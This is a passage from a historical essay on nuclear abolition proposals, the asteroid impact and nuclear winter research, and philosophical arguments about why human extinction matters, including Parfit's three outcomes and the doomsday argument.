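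The nuclear freeze campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, was gaining support in Congress when the book appeared. Schell did not start the campaign, which began in 1980, and his influence on it is hard to separate from the fear that Reagan's arms build-up had already caused. The freeze was far more modest than his own proposal, since it would have left about 50,000 warheads in place. In 1984 he worked briefly as a speechwriter for Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate. In a draft speech he conceded that fear was not a policy, but he thought any policy had to begin by facing the danger.

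Many experts on nuclear strategy were unimpressed. A Harvard study group that included Nye thought Schell's ideas about abolition were naive and dangerous, and wrote that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope". Schell agreed that deterrence had probably helped restrain the superpowers, but he doubted that it could keep working indefinitely.

Anders thought Schell had stolen his ideas. After a German magazine accused Schell of plagiarism, Anders supported the charge and joked that the pearl in the shell was called "Anders". He also admitted that he hadn't managed to finish reading Schell's book. A court cleared Schell. Both men wanted people to be more afraid, and both tried to write the history of a war that had not happened. But Anders often exaggerated on purpose to shock his readers, while Schell built his case from scientific reports and interviews.

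### Deterrence without weapons

Schell's critics could fairly say that a book demanding the end of national sovereignty gave governments little they could act on. He answered in *The Abolition* (1984) with a plan that kept sovereignty in place for the time being. As The New Republic explains it, the superpowers would recognise that neither could defeat the other, much as skilled chess players stop when they can see how a game will end. They would then agree to scrap their nuclear weapons, keep conventional forces, and let inspectors look for cheating.

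Deterrence would continue because every former nuclear power would still know how to build the bomb. If one country secretly made a few weapons and threatened another, the threatened country could rebuild its own and retaliate, so the cheater would have little to gain. Missile defences would be of little use against thousands of warheads, but they might stop the few that a cheater could hide. The warning time before a nuclear war would grow from minutes to weeks or months, which is the kind of safety that Schell's imaginary clock measured. He had already written in *The Fate of the Earth* that "Knowledge is the deterrent", but there he had meant it as a principle for a world without armies.

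Schell also changed his position on conventional weapons. In 1982 he had argued that nuclear disarmament could not happen while countries kept conventional weapons, because a country losing an ordinary war would be tempted to build the bomb. In *The Abolition*, he accepted that danger in order to offer a plan that governments might consider.

The plan also has a weakness that Schell had noticed in ordinary deterrence, where each side may attack first because it fears that the other is about to. Suppose one country could rebuild its weapons in six weeks and its rival in ten. In a serious crisis, the faster country might expect four weeks as the only nuclear power, long enough to bomb its rival's factories. The slower country would foresee this and want to start early. Disarmament would give diplomats more time, but it could also set off a race to rearm. Whether the world would be safer depends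 on how often such crises arise and how quickly inspectors can detect the first steps toward rearming.

Schell saw the plan as an interim step toward a new political order. Henry Kissinger and several other former American officials later endorsed the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, though few shared Schell's interest in ending national sovereignty.

### From the bomb to the climate

After the Cold War, Schell kept writing about nuclear weapons but gave more attention to climate change. In a 2007 conversation quoted by van Munster and Sylvest, he pointed out that people can ruin the planet just by going on living as they do, without doing anything fanatical. He called this the "extremism of the centre" and thought nuclear arsenals were another example, because respectable governments routinely maintained them. When he died in 2014, he was working on a book about the climate, which he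 had described to his German publisher as a second *Fate of the Earth*.

Van Munster and Sylvest use Schell's career to argue that the nuclear age and the Anthropocene belong to one history. They complain that scholars of international relations tend to treat nuclear weapons as a Cold War military subject and environmental danger as a separate, later one. Schell had connected the two in 1982, when he used research on the earth as a single system to explain how a nuclear war might end human life. Some geologists have proposed dating the start of the Anthropocene from the radioactive traces of bomb tests, but in 2024 their governing body refused to recognise the Anthropocene as a formal epoch.

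Van Munster and Sylvest are right about Schell. His early remarks on ozone, extinct species and the greenhouse effect show that he was thinking about ecology before climate change became a prominent issue. But in 1982 he mentioned global heating only briefly, and nearly all his ecological evidence concerned the effects of nuclear war. Van Munster and Sylvest also say that their discipline largely ignored his work, so while his career shows that nuclear and ecological thought could be combined, it doesn't show that later researchers got the idea from him.

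They also find that Schell wavered between concern for humanity and concern for all living things. One philosopher they cite found this "utterly puzzling" and objected that the book, by focusing on human extinction in a nuclear war, ignored the species that people were already wiping out. Schell did mention these species, estimating that about three were lost each day, and he wanted respect for the earth to be a principle of any new political order. But he also criticised environmentalists who treated people as intruders in nature.

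Much of this wavering disappears if one separates how people might die from why it would matter. Schell's account of how a nuclear war could cause extinction was ecological from the beginning, but his reasons for thinking extinction terrible were about people. The sterilising chemical in his thought experiment harms no other species, and many animals would probably do better once people were gone, but he still regarded human extinction as a supreme loss.

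Schell moved somewhat away from this position in his later writing. By 2011 he was warning that people could destroy the natural order as well as the human world, and he wanted them to find ways to value other species regardless of their usefulness. He still called human beings "the Earth's chief valuer", which he thought gave them a special responsibility for other species. He doubted that people knew enough about the earth to repair the damage through engineering.

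## Nuclear winter and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, 1980 to 1991

When *The Fate of the Earth* came out in 1982, scientists expected the dust and smoke from a nuclear war to cool the earth by about one degree Fahrenheit, so Schell based his case for possible extinction mainly on ozone loss. By the end of 1983, five American scientists were predicting a drop of tens of degrees. They had developed their methods by studying volcanoes, Martian dust storms and the asteroid that a Berkeley group had recently blamed for the dinosaurs' extinction.

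### The clay at Gubbio

At Gubbio, in central Italy, a centimetre of clay lies between rocks from the end of the dinosaurs' age and the rocks that formed afterwards. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal 10,000 times rarer in the earth's crust than in meteorites, as he explains in *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts*. A little meteorite dust falls all the time, so more iridium should mean that the clay took longer to settle. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found that the clay contained about 30 times as much iridium as the neighbouring rocks, far too much for the steady fall of dust to explain. Clay of the same age in Denmark contained about 160 times the usual amount.

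A nearby exploding star could also have scattered iridium, but it would have scattered plutonium-244 as well, and the team found none. In June 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had hit the earth, and they used the iridium to estimate its size. Each square centimetre of the Gubbio layer held about 8 billionths of a gram. The same amount over the whole earth would be about 40,000 tonnes. Meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per tonne, so an asteroid would need a mass of 80 billion tonnes to supply that much. The team assumed that only about a fifth of the asteroid became worldwide dust, a proportion they took from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. That raised the estimate to nearly 400 billion tonnes, or a rock about seven kilometres across. Other methods gave larger sizes, and the team settled on ten kilometres, give or take four.

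The impact would have thrown many times the asteroid's weight in pulverised rock into the stratosphere. Plants would have stopped growing in the darkness, and the plant-eaters would have starved, followed by the animals that ate them. The team again relied on Krakatoa to guess that the darkness had lasted several years. In 1982 Brian Toon, James Pollack and several colleagues calculated that so much dust would clump together and fall within months, which was still long enough for dinosaurs to starve.

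Many palaeontologists were unconvinced. In Montana, nobody had found dinosaur bones in the top three metres of rock below the iridium, which suggested that the animals had died out well before the impact. But dinosaur fossils are so rare that the most recent one found almost never comes from the last dinosaur that lived. Some geologists blamed enormous volcanic eruptions in India at about the same time, since volcanoes can bring up iridium from deep inside the earth. In 1984, researchers reported that quartz grains from the iridium layer had a pattern of fractures that geologists knew from meteorite craters and nuclear test sites. In 1991, Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the crater, about 180 kilometres across and deep under the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico, near the village of Chicxulub. Geologists working for an oil company had detected it more than ten years earlier, but few people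 had noticed.

The crater confirmed that something huge had hit the earth at the time of the extinction, which geologists now put at 66 million years ago, according to Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025). Researchers still argue over exactly how the animals died, including how far dust, soot and sulphur each dimmed the sun and whether the Indian eruptions played a part.

### From a war to the weather

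In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start vast fires whose smoke could block the sun. They wrote mostly about burning forests and did not calculate the effect on temperature. Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, took up the problem with Toon, Pollack, Thomas Ackerman and Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had presented the television series *Cosmos*. They became known as TTAPS, after their initials. All five had experience with events such as asteroid impacts, eruptions and dust storms on Mars, according to a 1985 article in Physics Today. Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, that they had first tried their method on volcanoes. Their calculations of how much a large eruption should cool the earth, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed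 well with measurements.

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, the scientific paper of the same name, then did the calculation for several dozen possible wars. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, set out the main assumptions for lay readers. In the baseline war, the two sides set off 10,400 explosions with a total power of 5,000 megatons, a little under 40% of what the superpowers had. A fifth of that power falls on cities and industry. The next step is to work out how much smoke the burning cities produce:

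| | Inner cities | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned (square kilometres) | 12,000 | 230,000 |
| Material burned per square centimetre (grams) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Share of it that becomes smoke | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 13 | 124 |

The last row follows from the three above it. Nine tenths of this smoke comes from the suburbs, so the total depends heavily on how far the fires would spread beyond the city centres, which nobody knew.

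The smoke's effect depends on how high it rises, because rain soon removes smoke that stays low, as it does with fallout. City fires can send smoke higher, and a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in wind from every side, can push some of it into the stratosphere. The black soot absorbs sunlight, which heats the air high up and leaves the ground cold and dark.

In the baseline case, only a few per cent of normal daylight reached the ground. Land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month and stayed below normal for 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the debate. For comparison, the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the earth by about 1°C on average, and Europe and New England had killing frosts the next summer.

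The most surprising result came from a much smaller simulated war, in which 1,000 explosions totalling 100 megatons burned the centres of 100 cities. This war used less than 1% of the world's nuclear firepower, yet the light again fell to a few per cent of normal, and the land froze for months. Sagan concluded that there was a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would cause a climatic catastrophe. But the group had assumed that 3.3% of what burned in these city centres would rise as smoke, three times the share in the baseline.

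The one-dimensional TTAPS model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, in which smoke and heat could move up and down but not sideways. It assumed that the smoke covered the northern hemisphere evenly from the start. Oceans hold a great deal of heat and would keep the coasts much warmer than the model predicted. Sagan estimated that air moving between sea and land would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He thought other simplifications made the results too mild. Hot smoke above cold ground would suppress the rising air that makes rain, so the smoke might stay up longer than it did in the model.

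That same year, the mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov and the climate scientist Georgiy Stenchikov, in Moscow, ran a three-dimensional model that included an ocean. They too found temperatures far below freezing over land. Their model was coarse, with only two layers of air and grid cells of 12 by 15 degrees, each larger than France.

### "Cannot be excluded"

Twenty scientists, including Sagan, wrote a companion paper on how the cold and dark would affect living things. Paul Ehrlich was the lead author, and his co-authors included George Woodwell, who had traced DDT through a Long Island estuary. People who had warned about population and pesticides were now working on nuclear war, which fits Zimmer's claim that ecological and nuclear thinking merged in the 1980s.

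*Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983) predicted that the darkness would stop most plant growth and the cold would ruin the harvest across the northern hemisphere. Survivors would be short of food and unfrozen water, in a landscape contaminated with fallout. As the smoke cleared, extra ultraviolet light would come through the damaged ozone layer. Many tropical species would die out because they have never had to survive frost. The paper concluded that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

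This is a weak, carefully worded claim. The biologists argued that the damage would be greater than anything people had experienced and that nobody knew how the different kinds of damage would combine, but they did not describe how the last people would die. The TTAPS paper was milder and described a serious threat to the survivors. The main difficulty for the extinction claim is that people in the southern hemisphere might survive. Sagan allowed that Argentina, Australia and South Africa might keep farming if the smoke there was thin, and a few million people with enough to eat could eventually repopulate the earth.

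Sagan argued that considering the worst case was still wise, because effects that earlier studies of nuclear war had overlooked had nearly always made things worse. He added that extinction would prevent all future generations from being born. His first point is true of ozone loss and smoke, but not of worldwide fallout, which had looked far deadlier in 1954 than it did by 1975.

### Publicity first, then a nuclear autumn

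About a hundred scientists examined the results at a closed meeting in April 1983. *Parade* published Sagan's article on Sunday 30 October, and the organisers announced the results at a conference in Washington over the next two days. The scientific papers did not appear until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticised this order of events and described how the organisers had promoted the story. It quoted someone named Porter, who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters came home short of news "and they had to come back and write about something else".

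Sagan had written in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. The April meeting was a serious attempt to meet that standard, but outside scientists could not check the calculations until seven weeks after the announcement. He also wrote that there seemed to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions, but disagreement soon emerged.

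The best-known challenge came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian laboratory. Their three-dimensional model included winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans, and more of the smoke rained out. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they reported that a summer war would cool the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere by roughly 10 to 15°C, more like autumn than winter, and that a winter war would have much less effect. They put the probability of the original apocalyptic conclusions at a "vanishingly low level".

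They didn't think the danger had gone away. A sudden drop of 10°C in July would destroy most of the grain in the northern hemisphere, and an international review had already concluded in 1985 that starvation could kill more people than the explosions. In their 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues said that the corrections had largely offset one another and that the predictions had changed relatively little. Yet they now gave an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C in the northern mid-latitudes, which would still ruin harvests but would no longer freeze a continent. The original figure had been about 30°C, even after Sagan's 30% reduction.

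In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia. The smoke made noon pitch dark around the Persian Gulf and cooled the area by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were safe. Sagan later listed this warning among his mistakes. The fires were only a partial test of how high smoke rises, because separate oil wells do not burn like a whole city.

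### What the models show now

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when climate models could simulate the smoke over a decade. They showed that sunlight heats the soot, causing the surrounding air to rise and carry it above the reach of rain. One model simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air, about as much as American and Russian weapons could still produce. The global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C for years and was still 4°C below normal after a decade. That average includes the oceans, so it is not directly comparable with the 1983 figures for land, but the cold lasted far longer than the TTAPS group expected. Using a newer model, Coupe and colleagues (2019) found that the smoke cleared sooner but the cooling was no smaller, with summer temperatures below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere.

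Researchers have also studied a war in which India and Pakistan drop 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. University scientists estimated that this would produce 5 million tonnes of soot and cool the earth by more than 1°C. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, studied the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. In their detailed simulation of the fires, most of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere. The university scientists replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled a place with too little to burn for a firestorm to develop. Scientists at Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, then found more cooling than the Los Alamos group had, but a faster recovery than the university scientists expected.

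Lili Xia and colleagues took the calculation from weather to food in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022). They fed the predicted temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, and then counted how many people each country could still feed. Some of their results, rounded, were:

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly (millions) | Without food after two years (millions) |
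|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small bombs | 5 | 27 | 250 |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger bombs | 47 | 160 | 2,500 |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 | 5,300 |

These figures assume that international trade stops and that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. People would surely try to adapt, though many would have to do it without fuel, fertiliser or a working government. Even in the worst case, about a billion people would still be alive and fed after two years, many of them in countries such as Australia. That would be by far the greatest disaster in history, but humanity would go extinct only if the survivors then died out for some other reason.

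The US Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) divides the problem into a chain of links from the use of weapons to the effects on society. The committee found large gaps in knowledge at every link and warned that the uncertainty accumulates. Suppose that the area burned, the fuel in it, the share that turns to soot and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere are each uncertain by a factor of two. If all four estimates are off by that much in the same direction, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere is off by a factor of 16. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so the typical error would be closer to a factor of four.

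The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout and gave no estimate of deaths. It pointed out that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has, and that countries would be more likely to fire about half their weapons than all of them. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the studies largely agree on what would happen if a lot of soot rose high enough, but disagree about whether that much would get there.

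Ross attributes much of the disagreement to who employs the scientists. Universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in keeping nuclear weapons usable, have mostly found mild ones. That interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions closely, but a scientist's employer doesn't always predict the result. Thompson and Schneider worked for a civilian centre, and the Livermore study moved part of the way towards the university results. In 2027 a United Nations scientific panel is due to publish the UN's first study of the subject since 1988.

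### Did it influence Reagan and Gorbachev?

Arms control officials had realised in 1975 that ozone loss might harm an attacker even if nobody fired back. Sagan thought nuclear winter would make such an attack suicidal. Existing arsenals would then work much like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, and Sagan wanted governments to cut them below his threshold. But the Pentagon told Congress in a 1985 report that the possible effects on the climate only made it more important to prevent nuclear war, which was already American policy, and that the United States could not "lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope".

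Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, argue that the theory helped to end the arms race. They are among the leading researchers on nuclear winter and say they are proud of their role. As evidence, they quote one statement each from Reagan and Gorbachev.

In a *New York Times* interview of February 1985, Ronald Reagan called nuclear winter "possible". He recalled the year without a summer and asked, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" with a nuclear war. So he took the theory seriously before he first met Mikhail Gorbachev that November. But he did not say that it had changed his policy, and he had already declared in April 1982, before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

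Gorbachev's statement is stronger. He told a journalist in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He was in a position to know, but he was describing his own motives about fifteen years afterwards, in a way that reflected well on him. Robock and colleagues cite no minutes of Soviet leadership meetings that show the theory affecting a decision, which would be much better evidence. Gorbachev also had other reasons to want cuts, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

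Robock and colleagues point out that the arms race was over before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the collapse can't have ended it. That is fair, but it rules out only one of the rival explanations. They also claim that nuclear states have not used their weapons because people now know about nuclear winter, but those states had not used them between 1945 and 1983 either, before nuclear winter was widely known.

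Such claims have become more exaggerated with repetition. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that both Reagan and Gorbachev had called the research a major factor in their cuts, but Reagan's interview doesn't support that. Tegmark had recently helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks.

There is better evidence that the research influenced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. Scientists presented their findings on how nuclear war would affect the climate and harvests at all three intergovernmental conferences that led up to the treaty, and many delegates learned there that a distant war could starve their own people. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

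### The trouble with the extreme case

Researchers worked out step by step how an asteroid impact or a nuclear winter might kill everyone, from the first explosion to the failure of plants. Later risk researchers used the same approach for other dangers. It lets specialists test one step without judging the whole forecast. It also shows where people might intervene. Governments could stop aiming nuclear weapons at cities, for example, or store more food.

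Critics attacked the most extreme forecast, and when it failed, the moderate ones lost credibility too. Thompson and Schneider still expected severe damage, but after 1986 many people in government took "nuclear autumn" to mean that scientists had disproved the theory. They again treated the threat as all or nothing, so a war that would starve billions of people without killing everyone came to look like a false alarm.

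When the National Academies presented their report in 2025, they asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice is sensible for working out what a nuclear war would probably be like, but less helpful for studying extinction, because only the most extreme cases could kill everyone, and the evidence for those cases is the weakest.

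## How philosophers made extinction a separate question, 1979 to 1996

Sagan's critics argued that a nuclear war would cause a milder "nuclear autumn" rather than a nuclear winter, and their figures implied that a great many people would survive even a very large war. Climate models can help estimate the number of survivors, but they can't show how much it matters whether that number is fifty million or zero. Schell thought it mattered more than anything else, and he had already separated the question from the bomb with his example of a sterilising chemical. Philosophers took up the general question of how bad it would be, whatever the cause, if there were no more people.

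### Jonas's duty to preserve humanity

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, had reached part of Schell's conclusion before him. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that earlier moral rules dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries because people's actions rarely affected anyone else, but that technology had since given humans power over the whole biosphere. People alive today had a prudential reason not to damage it, since they depended on it. Future people would depend on it too, so Jonas called the survival of the species "more than a prudential duty of its present members".

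In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas turned this idea into a rule that people must act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), an essay on the book, describes the rule as a reformulation of Kant's categorical imperative. Kant told people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Jonas thought this test was too weak, because a generation could consistently want everyone to live well now and let humanity end later.

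His rule mentions no weapon, so it covers ecological damage and genetic engineering as well as nuclear war. The word "genuine" makes it stricter than a rule that requires only survival. Jonas feared that genetic engineering might change human nature itself, whereas transhumanists such as Bostrom later welcomed such changes.

Jonas couldn't base the duty on the rights of future people, since people who may never exist have no rights. He argued instead that living things have purposes, that a world with purposes is better than one without, and that only human beings can take responsibility for protecting it. He concluded that their first responsibility is to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a thesis on Jonas, finds this argument untenable as it stands but tries to repair it. The last step looks especially weak. Responsibility can't exist without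 responsible beings, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to keep such beings in existence, just as nobody has a duty to make promises so that there will be promises to keep.

Jonas also held that people may gamble with their own lives but never with humanity's existence. This rule gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of extinction, and neither does Schell's claim that a small chance of extinction counts as a certainty.

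### Parfit's last one per cent

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked a narrower question that was easier to answer. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". He pointed out that the earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so killing the last 1% would also prevent almost all of civilisation's possible history. If that whole history lasted one day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

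Parfit said that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would count all the happy lives that extinction prevents. He noted that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already considered the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would agree because it expects the highest achievements to lie in the future. His example was non-religious ethics, which he thought very few people had made their life's work before about 1960.

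The conclusion depends on further premises. The survivors of the 99% war must be able to rebuild. In a world of 5 billion people, 50 million would survive, about as many as were alive 3,000 years ago, but they would live among ruins and perhaps in a damaged climate. Humanity must also be likely to last a long time if it avoids this war, and its future must be good on balance. Finally, people in the distant future must count about as much as people alive now. If the value of a life fell by 1% for each year of delay, as some economists discount future money, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a present one. Parfit rejected this kind of discounting.

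A few pages earlier, Parfit had admitted that he had no satisfactory theory about future people. Simply adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He hoped that someone would find a "Theory X" to avoid this. His claim about extinction doesn't depend on that theory, because people with different values can accept it. But they may disagree about how much worse extinction is. Someone who cares about great art has no obvious reason to think that ten times as many people would produce ten times as much value.

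### Sagan's 500 trillion people

The year before Parfit's book came out, Sagan estimated the number of people yet to be born in his *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear winter. Some people had told him that killing everyone was only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million. He replied that a successful species typically lasts about ten million years. If people live for about a century, that is 100,000 lifetimes, and a stable population of 5 billion gives 500 trillion future people. That is about a million times the death toll of a war that killed several hundred million.

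Applied to Parfit's comparison, Sagan's estimate reverses the order of the two differences:

| Lives lost | From peace to the 99% war | From the 99% war to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only people now alive | 4.95 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Counting Sagan's future people too | 4.95 billion | 500,000 billion |

In the first row, the step from the 99% war to extinction is a hundredth the size of the step from peace to the 99% war. In the second row, it is about 100,000 times larger. The table was calculated as if the survivors recover at once. If recovery took a thousand years, the 99% war would also prevent up to 50 billion births, but the step to extinction would still be about 9,000 times larger.

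The result is much more sensitive to how long humanity would otherwise last. If another disaster would end humanity in a thousand years, avoiding the nuclear war would allow only about 50 billion people to live, and the final step would be about ten times larger. Sagan based his ten million years on how long other species last, which may not apply to a species with nuclear weapons. Bostrom later got far larger totals by assuming that people would settle other parts of the universe.

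Sagan didn't think the number captured everything. He also listed culture, science and the lives of ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future, and called extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise".

### Did the all-or-nothing framing survive?

In the 1950s, the all-or-nothing view distinguished only between peace and nuclear war, and Kahn objected that it ignored the differences between one war and another. Parfit accepted such distinctions and agreed that a war that killed 99% of people would be much worse than peace, but he thought the most important difference was between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, had already identified a stronger version of this view as one of Schell's three basic claims, that extinction matters "immeasurably" more than the largest massacre short of it.

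By Sagan's figure, the 4.95 billion deaths in the 99% war are only about a hundred-thousandth of the loss from extinction. Someone who compared only these two totals might conclude that smaller disasters hardly matter.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a disaster can make extinction more likely without causing it directly. Suppose the 99% war leaves a 1% chance that the survivors will die out. If extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives, the expected loss is 5 trillion lives, about a thousand times the number who died in the war. Even a war that killed 10% of humanity, or 500 million people, would have an expected loss of another 500 million if it carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts Sagan's figure therefore has a strong reason to study how famines, wars and the collapse of governments might lead to extinction. Extinction can be sharply separated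 from smaller disasters only if one assumes that survivors always recover, and nobody knows how likely they are to do so.

### Is there a duty to create happy people?

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson had attacked this way of counting before Parfit or Sagan used it. In articles from 1967 onwards, he argued that morality requires people to make others happy, but not to create additional happy people. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a good life, they haven't deprived anyone, because the child never exists. By the same reasoning, Sagan's 500 trillion people lose nothing if they never exist. On this view, the second row of the table no longer counts, and the last 1% of deaths again matters about as much as any other 1%.

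Even on Narveson's view, the deaths of 5 billion people would be reason enough to prevent a nuclear war. His view matters when people have to choose which dangers to work on. Someone choosing between preventing a likely war that would kill a billion people and preventing a very unlikely plague that would kill everyone needs to know whether future people count.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), Jefferson McMahan, an American philosopher whom Parfit thanked for many discussions, tried to show that they do. He returned to Russell and Hook's dispute over whether it was better to be red or dead and added future generations to it. A columnist in *The Times* had recently argued that people who found the risks of deterrence worth taking for themselves need not hesitate to take them for their descendants, because descendants who are never born lose nothing, while descendants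 under Soviet rule might suffer.

McMahan replied that Soviet rule would change who had children together and when, and therefore which children were born. Eventually everyone alive would be someone who would never have existed without it, so Soviet rule would not have made them worse off as long as their lives were worth living. Someone who wants to spare distant generations from tyranny must therefore care about more than harm to particular people. McMahan thought such a person should care more that future people exist than that they escape Soviet rule, especially since no one could expect that rule to last forever.

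McMahan also attacked Narveson's position directly. Most people agree that it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but misery, because this would harm the child. McMahan argued that if a terrible life harms the person who lives it, a good life must benefit the person who lives it, and people have some reason to benefit others. A defender of Narveson can answer that the miserable child has a complaint, whereas a child who is never conceived does not.

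McMahan borrowed an example from Parfit to show that an act can be wrong even if nobody has a complaint. A policy slightly benefits people now but greatly lowers the quality of life a few centuries later, and it changes who is born. The later people have lives worth living and owe their existence to the policy, so they can't complain, yet the policy still seems wrong. This is a good argument against requiring a complaint, but it shows only that the quality of future lives matters. Narveson's defenders could accept that and remain neutral about how many people there are.

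### Reasons that need no such duty

Other reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on settling that dispute. McMahan repeated Schell's point that life would lose much of its meaning for a last generation, and added that the continued development of human culture has value in itself, whether or not the living would miss it. Adams (1989), in a review of Parfit's book, suggested that humanity's future is a vast project that people already share. Someone who takes part in a project has a reason not to let it fail, even if nobody had a duty to start it.

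These reasons support Parfit's ranking but not Sagan's multiplication. The loss of meaning affects only the living. A culture or a shared project may be worth great sacrifices to preserve, but its value doesn't obviously double when the number of people doubles.

To show why counting lives isn't enough, McMahan compared human extinction with a failure to settle a second planet that could support as many people as the earth. On Sagan's figures, each would prevent 500 trillion lives. If all that matters is the number of good lives, the two are equally bad, but hardly anyone thinks so. The best explanation is that extinction, unlike staying on one planet, also ends culture and makes the efforts of earlier generations pointless.

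McMahan had first used this example against Schell in "The End of the Future", a 1982 review in the *London Review of Books*. Schell had written that people should want others to be born "for their own sakes", and McMahan objected that this gave no more reason to prevent extinction than to fill a second planet. Four years later he withdrew the criticism as unjust, saying that the answer had been implicit in Schell's book.

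McMahan had therefore read Schell closely. Sagan had at least heard of Schell's book, since he named it in *Foreign Affairs* among popular works that some people called disreputable. Parfit listed it in his bibliography but didn't mention it in the passage on the three outcomes, so it is unclear whether Schell influenced that comparison. Parfit also cited a paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued that life might continue forever if it moved from organic to inorganic bodies, an idea close to the hopes of later transhumanists. Parfit was therefore reading about both nuclear fears and transhumanist ideas before existential-risk research existed, although historians have treated the two as rival origins of the field.

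Beard and Kaczmarek note in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that most people think causing human extinction would be very wrong, but that philosophers still debate why and how wrong it would be.

### The doomsday argument

In the early 1980s the physicist Brandon Carter found a reason to think extinction might be more likely than it seemed. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie developed the idea in print from 1989.

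Suppose an urn contains either 10 balls or 10,000, numbered from 1, and someone draws ball number 7 at random. The chance of drawing it is one in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and one in 10,000 if it holds 10,000. The draw is therefore a thousand times more likely if the urn holds 10 balls.

Carter and Leslie treated a person's place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. Suppose that about 60 billion people had been born by the time of someone's birth, and consider two possibilities: either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. If that person could equally well have been anyone in the whole of human history, the chance of being number 60 billion is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. Bayes's rule then says:

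new odds of the smaller total = old odds × (200 trillion ÷ 200 billion) = old odds × 1,000

The effect depends on how likely the smaller total seemed beforehand:

| Chance of only 200 billion people, before considering birth order | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |

A total of 200 billion people would leave 140 billion still to be born, or about a thousand years of births at recent rates. Leslie didn't conclude that humanity was doomed. The argument multiplies whatever risk other evidence suggests, so reducing that risk still helps.

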